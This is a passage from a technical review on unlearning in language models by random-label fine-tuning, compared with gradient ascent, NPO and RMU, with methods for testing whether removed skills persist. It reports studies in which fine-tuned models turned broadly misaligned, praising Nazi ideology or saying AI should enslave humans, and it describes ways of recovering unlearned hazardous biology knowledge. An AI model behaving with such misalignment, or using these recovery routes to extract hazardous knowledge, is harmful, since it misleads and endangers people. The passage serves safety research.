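Tasks similar to the target task need their own tests because general benchmarks can miss damage to them. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models that Bakman and colleagues trained on data-sharing advice, the share of bad answers rose from 2.4 to 31.2 per cent on privacy questions, but only from 0 to 0.8 per cent on a standard set of eight questions about general behaviour. Unlearning can also harm performance in the wider subject. *SoSBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for six scientific fields, reports that models that had unlearned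 hazardous biology and chemistry with RMU became less accurate on general tests that rely on science.

The unrelated tasks should include some that models forget easily. An evaluator who used only commonsense questions might see no damage, because those tasks held up best in the cross-task grid.

Scores on two-option questions don't measure how well a model can still write. Fine-tuning can make a model use the format of its training data in every reply. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that a pretrained model fine-tuned on code answered every question with code, even questions unrelated to programming. A model trained for 100 epochs on short answers might reply to a request for an essay with two words. An evaluator should grade open replies for coherence and relevance, and count how many contain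 only a short answer.

The last test matters because a model's written answers and multiple-choice probabilities can disagree. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on wrong written answers to questions in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. On new questions, the models wrote wrong answers, but their multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the right ones. A model trained on random labels could do the reverse, writing right answers while its multiple-choice probabilities fail to favour them.

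### When training on wrong answers changes general behaviour

Fine-tuning on random answers may change the model's general behaviour as well as its accuracy. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad examples of one narrow task starts to behave badly on unrelated ones. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. On selected questions unrelated to programming, it then gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, such as praising Nazi ideology or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had given a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as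 well as their content.

Wrong answers to ordinary questions can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including mathematics and science. Every set of wrong answers led to broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. They traced much of the effect to internal features that represent characters, above all a "toxic persona". They propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the characters that would give such answers, which also brings out those characters' other behaviour.

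The study by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues is the closest to random-label fine-tuning, because its training answers were wrong but otherwise harmless. They had a model write incorrect answers and rewrite them three times to make them worse, then sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on each level. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability.

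The most extreme trivia answers were absurd as well as false. One of them has the Eiffel Tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico, while one of the mildest puts it in Madrid. A wrong option in a science exam is more like the mild answers, so the highest figures may not apply even to training on flipped labels.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to a conflict between what the model states and what it still represents as true. To test this, they trained the model on 12 false facts, one at a time. The more strongly a probe of the model's activations still favoured the true version, the more misaligned the model was, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

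### How robust the effect is

Emergent misalignment doesn't appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. But in the wrong-answer experiments of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, misalignment also rose with wrongness in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same size as the model Zhang and colleagues used.

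Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment came late in training. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned of the task. Betley and colleagues found no such clear gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned in a 32-billion-parameter model, and they doubt that early stopping is enough. If long training is a risk, it may apply to random-label training, where runs can be long. A full run by Zhang and colleagues presented 100,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 5,400 in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. However, the two used different optimisers, and the sizes of the weight changes aren't directly comparable.

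Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier researchers had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the effect, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that a loss of ability can look like misalignment on the usual tests. This is a particular risk after random-label training, since a model trained to guess may give dangerous medical advice only because it can no longer answer correctly.

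### Random answers are a different case

All these experiments used deliberately wrong answers. Random answers to a two-option question are right half the time on average, and no published study appears to have tested whether training on them causes emergent misalignment.

The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning on mixtures of right and wrong answers. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets in which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the answers were correct. In finance, health and law, noticeable misalignment appeared only when more than 75 per cent of the answers were wrong, and for code it didn't appear at all. They warn in their conclusion that as little as 10 per cent wrong data can cause serious harm, but their results on moral alignment don't support this.

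Wang and colleagues found a lower threshold for health advice, where 25 per cent wrong answers were enough, though code took 75 per cent. So a training set that is half wrong isn't automatically safe. But in both studies each question had one fixed answer, written out as text or code, whereas redrawn labels give the model both answers to the same question over time.

The loss gives some reason to expect random labels to have a weaker effect. The average loss is the same for a character that is confidently wrong and one that is equally confident and right. It is lowest when probability is split evenly across the answers, so in the long run training favours neither lying nor honesty.

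The early training steps are more worrying because, while the model still favours the right answer, random labels on average push it in the same direction as flipped labels, only less strongly. If early training on wrong answers is enough to strengthen a bad character, random labels might do so too before the model reaches chance. The conflict that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe could also arise if the model still represents the right answer but gives the wrong one half the time.

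An experimenter could test these effects directly by fine-tuning four copies of a chat model on the same two-option questions. One copy would get correct answers, one would get random answers redrawn each time a question appears, one would get random answers chosen once and then kept, and one would get answers that are always wrong. Answer lengths and the number of training steps should be the same for all four. The experimenter would then ask each copy open questions about unrelated subjects and grade the replies separately for incoherence, ignorance and malice.

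Some of those questions should imitate the format of the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the figure was 25 per cent when the instructions asked for answers laid out like code. A model trained on random answers with a helpful retain set could likewise pass an ordinary conversation test and still behave badly when a question comes with two options.

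## Testing whether the skill is still inside the model

A model that scores 50 per cent on new science questions may have lost the ability to identify the right answer, or it may still work out the right answer internally but not use it when choosing. An ordinary user can't tell these two cases apart, but in the second, someone who can train the model further may get the skill back quickly. Tests for a hidden skill range from changing the prompt to retraining the model, and tests that make bigger changes tend to reveal more of the skill.

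### Changing only the prompt

The easiest test is to reword the question without changing the model. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), a separate group from the one behind the random-label study, tried this in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They made three models unlearn news articles, the Harry Potter books and WMDP's biology material, using six methods that included versions of gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. They then took questions that a model had answered correctly before unlearning and wrongly afterwards. For each question, they deleted one word at a time to find which words most affected the original model's answers, then added an instruction to focus on those words.

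On average across the six methods, this brought back 51 per cent of the lost answers for the news articles, 31 per cent for the books and 54 per cent for the biology questions. The biology figure may be too high, because the researchers tried many combinations of words on each question. If one correct answer was enough to count as a success, a model guessing among four options would have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding within four independent tries.

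A model is more likely to guess correctly when a question has only two answer options. An evaluator testing a model after random-label fine-tuning should therefore use the validation set to choose one rewording, then check whether it raises accuracy across the whole test set.

### Linear probes

A linear probe bypasses the model's own choice of answer. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a question together with one of its two answers and recorded the hidden state at the fifth-last layer, which is the 28th of 32 in Llama 2 7B. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from the hidden state whether the answer was correct. In a standard linear probe, the estimated probability is

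P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, and w and b are the probe's weights. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the language model.

A hidden state in this model has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has more weights than there are training questions and could fit almost any set of labels. To limit overfitting, Zhang and colleagues penalised large weights, used a validation set to decide when to stop, and scored the probe on the test set. They chose the fifth-last layer because all but the very early and very late layers gave similar results.

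The researchers probed the model after pretraining, after fine-tuning on correct answers and after training on random ones. Probe accuracy hardly changed, even on tasks where the model had started to guess on new questions. Because the probe method was the same before and after forgetting, this comparison is fair, and it suggests that random labels changed how the model uses the information more than whether the model has it. The probe's score isn't directly comparable with the model's, because the probe judges each answer separately while the model compares two.

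A model can guess while its hidden states still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For two single-token answers, the model's preference is (u₁ − u₂)·h, where h is now the final hidden state and u₁ and u₂ are the output layer's weights for the two tokens. If h indicates the right answer along a direction perpendicular to u₁ − u₂, the model has no preference, but a probe can use that direction to find the answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if moving the hidden state in some direction raises every token's score equally, the output probabilities don't change, however much information lies along that direction.

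### How probes can mislead

A probe trains on correct answers, so the probe itself may learn part of the task. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task has random labels, so any success on it comes from the probe, not from what the model represents. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, an evaluator can't tell whether the probe found the real property or exploited something irrelevant.

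That control doesn't help much with exam questions. If every question has its own random label, a probe can memorise the training labels but will score about 50 per cent on new questions, so selectivity is just the probe's accuracy above chance. A better control is to run the same probe on a model that never had the skill, since classifiers can do well above chance even on untrained networks, as Ketha and Ramaswamy found with images. An evaluator can also train a probe on the answers without the questions, to check whether length or wording is enough to identify the correct ones.

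How much a probe can learn from its own training examples depends on the task. A probe trained on a thousand labelled sentences might learn a good deal about grammar, even if the hidden states encode only each sentence's words and structure. But it can't learn which gas plants take in from a thousand science questions unless one of them covers photosynthesis. Success on ARC Challenge, the harder science questions on which the model fell to 50 per cent, would therefore be stronger evidence of a hidden skill than success on grammar.

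A probe can also fail when the information is present. The model may represent the answer in a form that a linear classifier can't detect, store it in another layer, or not activate it for that prompt. Deeb and Roger point out that probes score poorly on models unlearned with RMU, even though jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) can still extract the information.

Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered more of the unlearned knowledge with a stronger probe. They gave each layer a copy of the model's output layer and trained it to write out the answers to 80 per cent of the forget-set questions, then tested it on the other 20 per cent. Asked in what year a television presenter had hosted a stag party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the probe on an intermediate layer gave the correct year, 2005. The probe also recovered a lot of hazardous biology knowledge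 after unlearning with RMU, which had seemed effective when earlier work tested it with linear probes.

The stronger probe can also learn more from its own training data. The output layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights, though Reisizadeh and colleagues call the probe lightweight. One of their forget sets has 400 questions about only 20 invented authors, so unless the split kept each author's questions together, the probe was tested on people it had already seen other facts about in training.

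### Retraining on independent facts

Deeb and Roger's retraining test deals with this problem by using facts that nobody could guess from one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. If retraining on some of the unlearned facts brings back the others, the retraining can't have taught the model those answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

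Deeb and Roger split each dataset into five groups of 157 questions. They retrained the model, usually Llama 3 8B, on four groups (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with a different test group. Three datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and a filtered version of WMDP. The fourth contained the invented birthdays. They unlearned the facts as plain statements but retrained and tested with four-option questions, so the results wouldn't depend on a single format.

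One of their three unlearning methods, the random-incorrect-answer method, is closely related to random-label fine-tuning. The trainer turns each wrong option into a statement and trains the model on all of these statements, along with ordinary training on a retain set. For the Spanish question, the statements give 1971, 1973 and 1978 but never the correct year, so this method has the same drawback as flipped labels.

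This method lowered accuracy less than gradient difference and RMU did. To measure how much came back after retraining, Deeb and Roger define

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are on the test facts. The rate was at least 88 per cent for knowledge from pretraining. For the birthdays, it was below 35 per cent after unlearning with random incorrect answers or gradient difference, but high after unlearning with RMU.

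An invented example shows how to read these figures. Suppose the original model scores 80 per cent after retraining, and compare two unlearned models:

| Unlearned model | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining | Recovery rate | Recovery above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge hidden | 40% | 74% | 74/80 = 0.93 | 49/55 = 0.89 |
| Knowledge gone | 25% | 25% | 25/80 = 0.31 | 0/55 = 0 |

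The last column corrects for guessing by subtracting 25 percentage points from both accuracies. Without this correction, a model that has lost everything still has a recovery rate of 0.31. The result for birthdays is therefore stronger than it looks. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, it scored at most 31.2 per cent on the test group. If the original model scored between 90 and 100 per cent, that is a recovery rate of 0.31 to 0.35, so a rate below 0.35 is about what complete removal would produce.

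The recovery rate also doesn't account for how far accuracy fell before retraining, so a method that does nothing has a rate of 1. This matters for random incorrect answers, which left more of the accuracy intact. An evaluator should therefore also report the score from before retraining.

Deeb and Roger's choice of settings slightly favours retraining. They picked the best of six epochs and six learning rates using the same questions on which they report accuracy. With 157 questions and two runs, the margin of error is up to 5.5 points, so picking the best score could add a few points, but not enough to explain a recovery this large.

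A low recovery rate is less conclusive than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. Recovery also depends on the retraining settings. Deeb and Roger tried one method designed to resist fine-tuning and recovered the information only after a more extensive search over learning rates and epochs.

### Why the test doesn't carry over to skills

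The design works for facts because learning one doesn't teach another, whereas practising a skill on some examples teaches the rest. A model that has forgotten multiplication might relearn it from 628 worked problems and then solve 157 new ones, so its recovery wouldn't show that the skill had still been in the model. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test doesn't cover abilities such as coding. They removed WMDP questions that tested skills, such as working out which inputs would make a function return a certain value.

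School science falls somewhere between the two. Retraining a model on photosynthesis questions won't teach it the boiling point of helium, but it may teach it how exam questions work and which wrong answers are implausible. An evaluator could group the questions by the facts they need, then retrain on some groups and test on others, though these general exam skills would still carry over.

A fast recovery suggests that the skill is still inside the model, even without independent questions. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), gradient ascent lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.8 to 38.9 per cent. Training a small adapter on 100 examples from the same subject then raised it to 61.0 per cent in 25 steps. A hundred examples could hardly teach the model that much biology, but they could restore its ability to answer such questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026)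 identifies syntax, the form of the retraining sentences, as a hidden driver of this kind of recovery.

An evaluator could test whether a skill survives random-label fine-tuning by retraining the model on correct answers to an unrelated task in the same two-option format. Suppose a model guesses on science questions after random-label training, but its science accuracy returns after retraining on pronoun puzzles. The puzzles can't have taught it science, so it must have kept the skill but learned a general habit of guessing. If accuracy doesn't return, the model may have lost the skill, or it may have learned to guess only on science questions.

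### Comparing with a model that never had the skill

For retraining on the skill itself, the missing piece is a baseline. Deeb and Roger object that the number of steps a model needs to relearn something doesn't show whether that thing was hidden or gone, because nobody knows how many steps to expect. A comparable model that never had the skill would supply that number. The evaluator would retrain both models on the same examples until they reached the same accuracy and calculate

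savings = 1 − (steps for the unlearned model / steps for the control)

If the unlearned model needs 200 steps and the control needs 1,000, the savings are 0.8. If both need 1,000, there is no sign from retraining that the old skill remains.

The control needs to be good at everything else, because general ability makes new skills easier to learn. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained on data without the programming language Rust. When Rust was put back in the data, the model matched the accuracy of an unfiltered model after training on only 13 to 28 per cent as much Rust, at the three points compared. A tester who saw only this quick progress might have concluded that the model already knew Rust.

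Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, show how to choose the controls. They trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. A model that switched from German to French soon predicted German text from speech hardly better than from shuffled audio. When retrained on German, such models reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8 per cent fewer steps than models that had switched from English to French.

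The English-to-French models had also learned and lost a language, so the remaining advantage must come from German itself. A control for random-label fine-tuning should likewise go through the same number of random-label steps on another task, since that training may itself change how fast a model learns. A saving of 13 or 14 per cent suggests that the models kept useful traces of German, mostly in their early layers, rather than an intact ability that no longer shows in their output.

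How much faster a model relearns the task may also depend on how long the forgetting stage lasts. Luo and colleagues retrained their small grammar models at different points after they had stopped producing text with the missing rules. Models retrained early on relearned most of those rules much faster than a network with random weights learned them. After very long fine-tuning, they relearned all but the highest-level rule more slowly than the random network did. This fits their finding that internal representations disappear long after the behaviour does. Fine-tuning on random labels may not have the same effect.

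Pretraining a second large model on data without any science is rarely practical. The comparison is more practical with small models, which Lee and colleagues used to test unlearning under ideal conditions. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean and another on English alone. In a second experiment, one model with 300 million parameters learned all four arithmetic operations and another learned only addition and subtraction. In each experiment, they then trained the model with the extra skill to copy the output probabilities of the model without it, until the two models' probabilities were almost identical. This training covered the extra skill (Korean, or multiplication and division) as well as everything else.

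The copying model's outputs suggested that it had forgotten the skill as well as any model could. Lee and colleagues then retrained it and the model that had never had the skill on the missing material for up to 500 steps, trying ten learning rates. The copying model recovered the skill much faster than the other model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned the skill about as slowly as the model that had never had it, so the copying model's faster recovery must have come from its old weights.

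### Training a fresh model on the outputs

This result also suggests that distillation could remove a hidden skill. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned a skill and the student starts from random weights, the student can learn only what still shows in the teacher's outputs.

Lee and colleagues tried this after three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training toward uniform outputs, which is the soft-target counterpart of training on random labels. In both experiments, the students relearned the skill more slowly than their teachers, and some took almost as long as a model that had never learned it. For arithmetic, the benefit was smallest after RMU, which had also damaged addition and subtraction the most.

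A completely fresh student took as many training steps as pretraining the original model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the weights only partly:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is a set of random starting weights, β sets their scale, and α controls how much of the unlearned model to discard. They then distilled the unlearned model into this damaged copy until the copy regained at least 95 per cent of the unlearned model's performance on the material to keep, or had trained on all the pretraining data once. Larger values of α made the skill harder to relearn, but the copy needed more training to recover. At the strongest setting, the copy was as hard to retrain as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. The method required labelling only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining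 data as material to forget or keep.

The results were weaker on a realistic model. With Gemma 2 2B and WMDP, a reset of α = 0.25 slowed relearning but lowered MMLU, a general exam benchmark, from 0.55 to 0.49. At α = 0.6, the value that worked well in the small models, MMLU fell to 0.25, the score expected from random guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair training, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as Gemma's pretraining. A company with the original data and more computing power might do better, but this hasn't been shown.

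Lee and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning on random answers to two-option questions. With this method, distillation should help only when forgetting has already spread. It hadn't spread on ARC Easy, so a student model could still learn school science from the fine-tuned model's outputs. A student could also pick up a skill that the fine-tuned model still showed in another format.

### Recoverable or destructive

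Training harder is another way to try to remove what is left of the skill, but it may damage the model's other abilities. Zhang, Qian and colleagues saved five checkpoints during each unlearning run, and deliberately made some runs longer than usual. For each checkpoint, they measured the share of forgotten answers that came back when they emphasised words in the prompt. They also call this the recovery rate, but it differs from Deeb and Roger's ratio. They measured a destructive rate as well, based on how often the model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers.

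No method did well on both measures. One version of NPO was easy to reverse early in training and became destructive later, while RMU did less damage but its recovery rate was hard to reduce. Zhang, Qian and colleagues conclude that current methods tend to be either recoverable or destructive, with a narrow and unstable range in between.

The trade-off isn't necessarily fixed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that adding a term that acts on the model's internal representations lowered its accuracy on WMDP and on a set of facts about years after relearning. But these were again tests of knowledge. For random-label fine-tuning, an evaluator could keep checkpoints throughout the run and plot the savings in relearning the target skill and the loss of accuracy on unrelated tasks for each one. If the savings fall only when accuracy on unrelated tasks also falls,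 the training is removing the skill by damaging the model.

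## Random labels compared with gradient ascent and its successors

Gradient ascent is one of the most common ways to make a language model unlearn something, and many newer methods are attempts to fix its faults. Each step raises the loss on the old answers, so the model only learns to avoid them. Random-label fine-tuning also uses gradients, but each step lowers the loss on new answers, so the model learns to give those instead.

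### Formulas for the main methods

Let L_forget be the average loss on the original answers in the forget set, and L_retain the average loss on the retain set. Gradient ascent reverses the sign in the ordinary training step:

θ ← θ + η∇L_forget

Gradient ascent on L_forget is the same as minimising −L_forget. The loss on an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Because p can approach zero during training, −L_forget can fall without limit.

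Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L = −L_forget + λL_retain

The second term protects other abilities, but it doesn't stop the first from falling. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* that the two terms can conflict during training and are hard to balance.

The KL-regularised form replaces L_retain with a measure of how far the model has moved from the original:

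L = −L_forget + λ KL(P₀‖P)

P₀ and P are the next-token distributions of the original and current models on the retain set. Gradient difference raises the probability of the token that comes next in the retain text, while the KL term keeps the probabilities of all tokens near their original values. Yao, Xu and Liu found that the KL term preserved a model's answers to ordinary prompts better than training on the text itself did.

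Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the direction of ascent but makes the push fade. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to an old answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss for that answer is

(2/β) ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant that the trainer chooses. The gradient is the same as for ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). Before training r is 1, so this factor is also 1 and the first step is identical to gradient ascent. As the old answer becomes less likely, the factor shrinks toward zero. The loss can't fall below zero, which is the main improvement on ascent. But it is lowest when the old answer has no probability left, so NPO doesn't aim for chance either.

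SimNPO drops the original model from the formula and replaces r with the answer's probability, adjusted for length. This saves memory, but the factor no longer depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point.

Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's hidden states instead of its answers. The researchers who built WMDP introduced it, with a loss of the form

L = ‖h − c·u‖² (forget set) + λ‖h − h₀‖² (retain set)

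Here h is the hidden state at one chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's hidden state for the same text, u is a random direction fixed throughout training, and c is a scale. Like random-label training, RMU trains toward a random target, and its loss has a minimum. But the target is the same for every text in the forget set, and the loss doesn't depend on the output probabilities, so there is no particular reason to expect an even split between two answers.

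### How hard each method pushes

The methods are easy to compare in the two-option case from earlier. If p is the probability of the correct answer, gradient ascent minimises ln p, and the slope of this loss with respect to the log-odds is 1 − p. The slope for random labels is p − ½. A positive slope means a training step lowers p. The table below also includes flipped labels, and NPO with β = 1 for a model that started at p = 0.99.

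| Probability of the correct answer | Gradient ascent | NPO | Flipped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

When the model is 99 per cent sure of the right answer, random labels produce an average gradient 49 times as large as that of gradient ascent. At chance, the average gradient from random labels falls to zero, while the gradient from ascent is still growing and is largest when the model is almost certain of the wrong answer. Flipped labels also make the model confidently wrong, but their gradient is largest at the start.

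This makes ascent difficult to stop at the right moment. Suppose training moves each question's log-odds separately, at a rate proportional to the slope. Ascent then takes about eight times as long as random labels to lower p from 0.99 to 0.6. Its next drop, from 0.6 to 0.1, takes only about a twenty-fifth as long as the first. A trainer who checks the model occasionally could see almost no change for most of the run and then find p far below chance.

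An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales small gradients, would reduce the initial delay but not change how the push is divided among questions in the same batch. If the model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.99 and another 0.6, ascent pushes 40 times as hard on the second, whereas random labels push about five times as hard on the first. Ascent therefore starts with the questions on which the model is least confident. If training stops when average accuracy reaches 50 per cent, the model may be confidently wrong on some questions and confidently right on others.

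With a whole vocabulary, the methods also differ in which tokens gain the probability that the old token loses. A gradient ascent step lowers the old token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. The most likely alternative therefore gains the most, and gains even more on the next step. Training on uniformly random tokens evens out the probabilities instead, lowering the score of any token whose probability is above 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, and raising the rest.

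This may be part of why ascent so often ends in repetition. Huang and colleagues define collapse as a state in which the model gives nearly all its probability to the same token in almost any context. When Yao, Xu and Liu made three models unlearn a Harry Potter book, the models mostly completed passages from it by repeating a single character. Adding random replies to the training did not change this.

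### Adding new answers to ascent

Yao, Xu and Liu give an argument for combining the two approaches that fits the table well. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the old answer. A small ascent step raises that loss by about η‖g‖², which is tiny when the model is sure of the answer, because g is then close to zero. If the step also trains the model toward a random reply with gradient g′, the loss rises by about

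η(‖g‖² − g·g′)

The second part helps whenever g and g′ point in opposite directions. In the two-option case at p = 0.99, ascent alone contributes 0.01², or 0.0001. A coin-flip label adds 0.01 × 0.49 on average, making the total about 50 times as large. The benefit is less certain for free text, where Yao, Xu and Liu claim only that a random reply has some chance of pointing in the right direction.

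Adding random labels doesn't necessarily give ascent a place to stop, however. With equal weights, the two slopes add up to

(1 − p) + (p − ½) = ½

so the push is the same at every value of p. The combined loss has a minimum only if the random labels have more than twice the weight of ascent, and even then it lies below chance. With four times the weight, for example, it is at p = ⅓.

Their experiments also show that the loss is a poor guide to progress under ascent. In OPT-1.3B, the loss on harmful answers rose above 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful answers. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when its replies to these prompts were blank. By then ascent alone had also ruined its answers to some ordinary questions. The mismatch may arise because a few very unlikely tokens can make the total loss enormous while the model can still express the same idea in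 other words. With random labels the minimum loss is known in advance, so it is at least possible to tell when training has reached it.

Results with random replies varied between models. When the researchers added random replies to gradient ascent, the share of distinct tokens in the models' responses to new harmful prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.82 in OPT-1.3B but fell from 0.96 to 0.17 in Llama 2 7B. These results don't isolate the effect of the random replies, because the researchers also changed other settings between runs. For Llama 2, the weight on ascent was 40 times as large in the run with random replies.

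Two more recent proposals also try to make ascent more stable. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, pair each example in the forget set with K − 1 harmless ones. These are similar examples from the retain set, text from another language model, or replies such as "I don't know". In its most successful form the loss is

−(1 + s(K − 1)/K) L_forget + (s/K) Σ L_harmless

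where s is a positive number that the trainer chooses. This is close to gradient difference with a retain set matched to each forgotten item, and it still has no minimum.

They tested it on TOFU's invented authors. The score is the p-value from a statistical comparison with a model that never saw the forgotten authors, so 1 means the test finds no difference. With the best setting, the score rose substantially only in OPT-2.7B, from 0.05 to 0.40. It rose from 0.05 to 0.10 in Phi-1.5B and stayed below 0.01 in Llama 2 7B.

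Huang and colleagues avoid ascent altogether. They first train the model to memorise the forget set even better, while a KL term keeps its predictions on the retain set steady. Then they move the original weights the opposite way:

θ_forget = θ₀ − α(θ_memorised − θ₀)

The resulting change in the weights points in roughly the same direction as the change from NPO but did much less damage in tests. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, Llama 2 7B started with a score of 55.2 on the knowledge it was meant to keep. Gradient ascent and NPO both lowered that score to zero, while the new method with α = 4 kept it at 54.9.

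It also lowered the score for the forgotten articles to 1.6, compared with 33.1 for a model that had never trained on them. This is far too much forgetting if the aim is to imitate that model. Huang and colleagues prove that the memorising stage converges without collapsing, but the final model comes from extrapolation, and α determines how far that extrapolation goes.

### An early comparison on computer code

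In their 2024 study of Yi-6B, Yao and colleagues also used gradient ascent and several variants to make the model unlearn the two thousand code files. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The table compares these methods with random tokens. HumanEval is the programming test mentioned earlier, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Next-token accuracy on the files | HumanEval | GSM8K | Operations (10¹⁷) |
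|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.7% | 16.46% | 33.6% | – |
| Random tokens | 78.0% | 10.98% | 29.5% | 2.95 |
| Gradient ascent | 78.2% | 14.63% | 35.1% | 2.95 |
| Ascent + training on similar code | 76.9% | 2.44% | 31.0% | 5.90 |
| Ascent + training on general text | 78.8% | 14.63% | 33.5% | 5.90 |
| Ascent + KL term on similar code | 78.8% | 14.63% | 35.0% | 5.90 |

Random tokens and ascent made the model forget the files to about the same degree, judging by next-token accuracy. But after training on random tokens, the model could no longer solve nine of the 27 programming problems it had solved before, compared with three after ascent. The gap is small, but it remained when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, where the average scores were 11.4 per cent for random tokens and 14.8 per cent for ascent. The damage also depended on the material, since neither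 method changed the model's HumanEval score when it unlearned a hundred books.

Both methods need the same amount of computation for training, since each processes the forget set once. Yao and colleagues estimate this computation as six operations per parameter per token. Adding a retain set of the same size doubles it. Even the most computationally intensive of these runs would need less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation for retraining from scratch.

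Gradient difference using similar code as the retain set had the worst HumanEval score. This is surprising because it was also the least sensitive to the learning rate and the number of steps. Stable predictions on ordinary text evidently didn't guarantee that the model could still write working programs.

### Making code models drop old functions

A more recent comparison uses newer models and a more practical target, deprecated library functions. Developers often replace old functions in a software library and mark them as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using them. In PyTorch, for example, torch.linalg.norm replaces torch.norm. A code model trained on older programs may keep suggesting the old version.

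In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried eight unlearning methods on this problem in three code models. They had each model complete unfinished pieces of real programs, five times per piece, and kept a piece only if at least one completion used the old function, so that there was something to unlearn. They put half of the pieces for each function in the forget set and held out the rest. To build the retain set, they chose, for each forget-set piece, one of the model's own completions that used the most common alternative function.

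The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, with 3,012 held-out pieces. The first two columns show the percentage of held-out completions that used the old function or its official replacement. The third measures how similar the model's completions of unrelated code were to the original model's, with 100 meaning identical.

| Method | Old function | Replacement | Similarity on unrelated code | HumanEval |
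|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.90 | 19.95 | – | 51.83 |
| Random labels | 0.07 | 0.03 | 15.8 | 0.61 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.95 | 4.04 | 54.9 | 42.68 |
| SimNPO | 1.42 | 0.59 | 49.6 | 41.46 |
| Ascent with KL term | 3.62 | 14.40 | 71.8 | 50.61 |
| Gradient difference | 5.06 | 35.76 | 96.3 | 51.22 |
| NPO | 12.86 | 28.11 | 93.0 | 53.05 |

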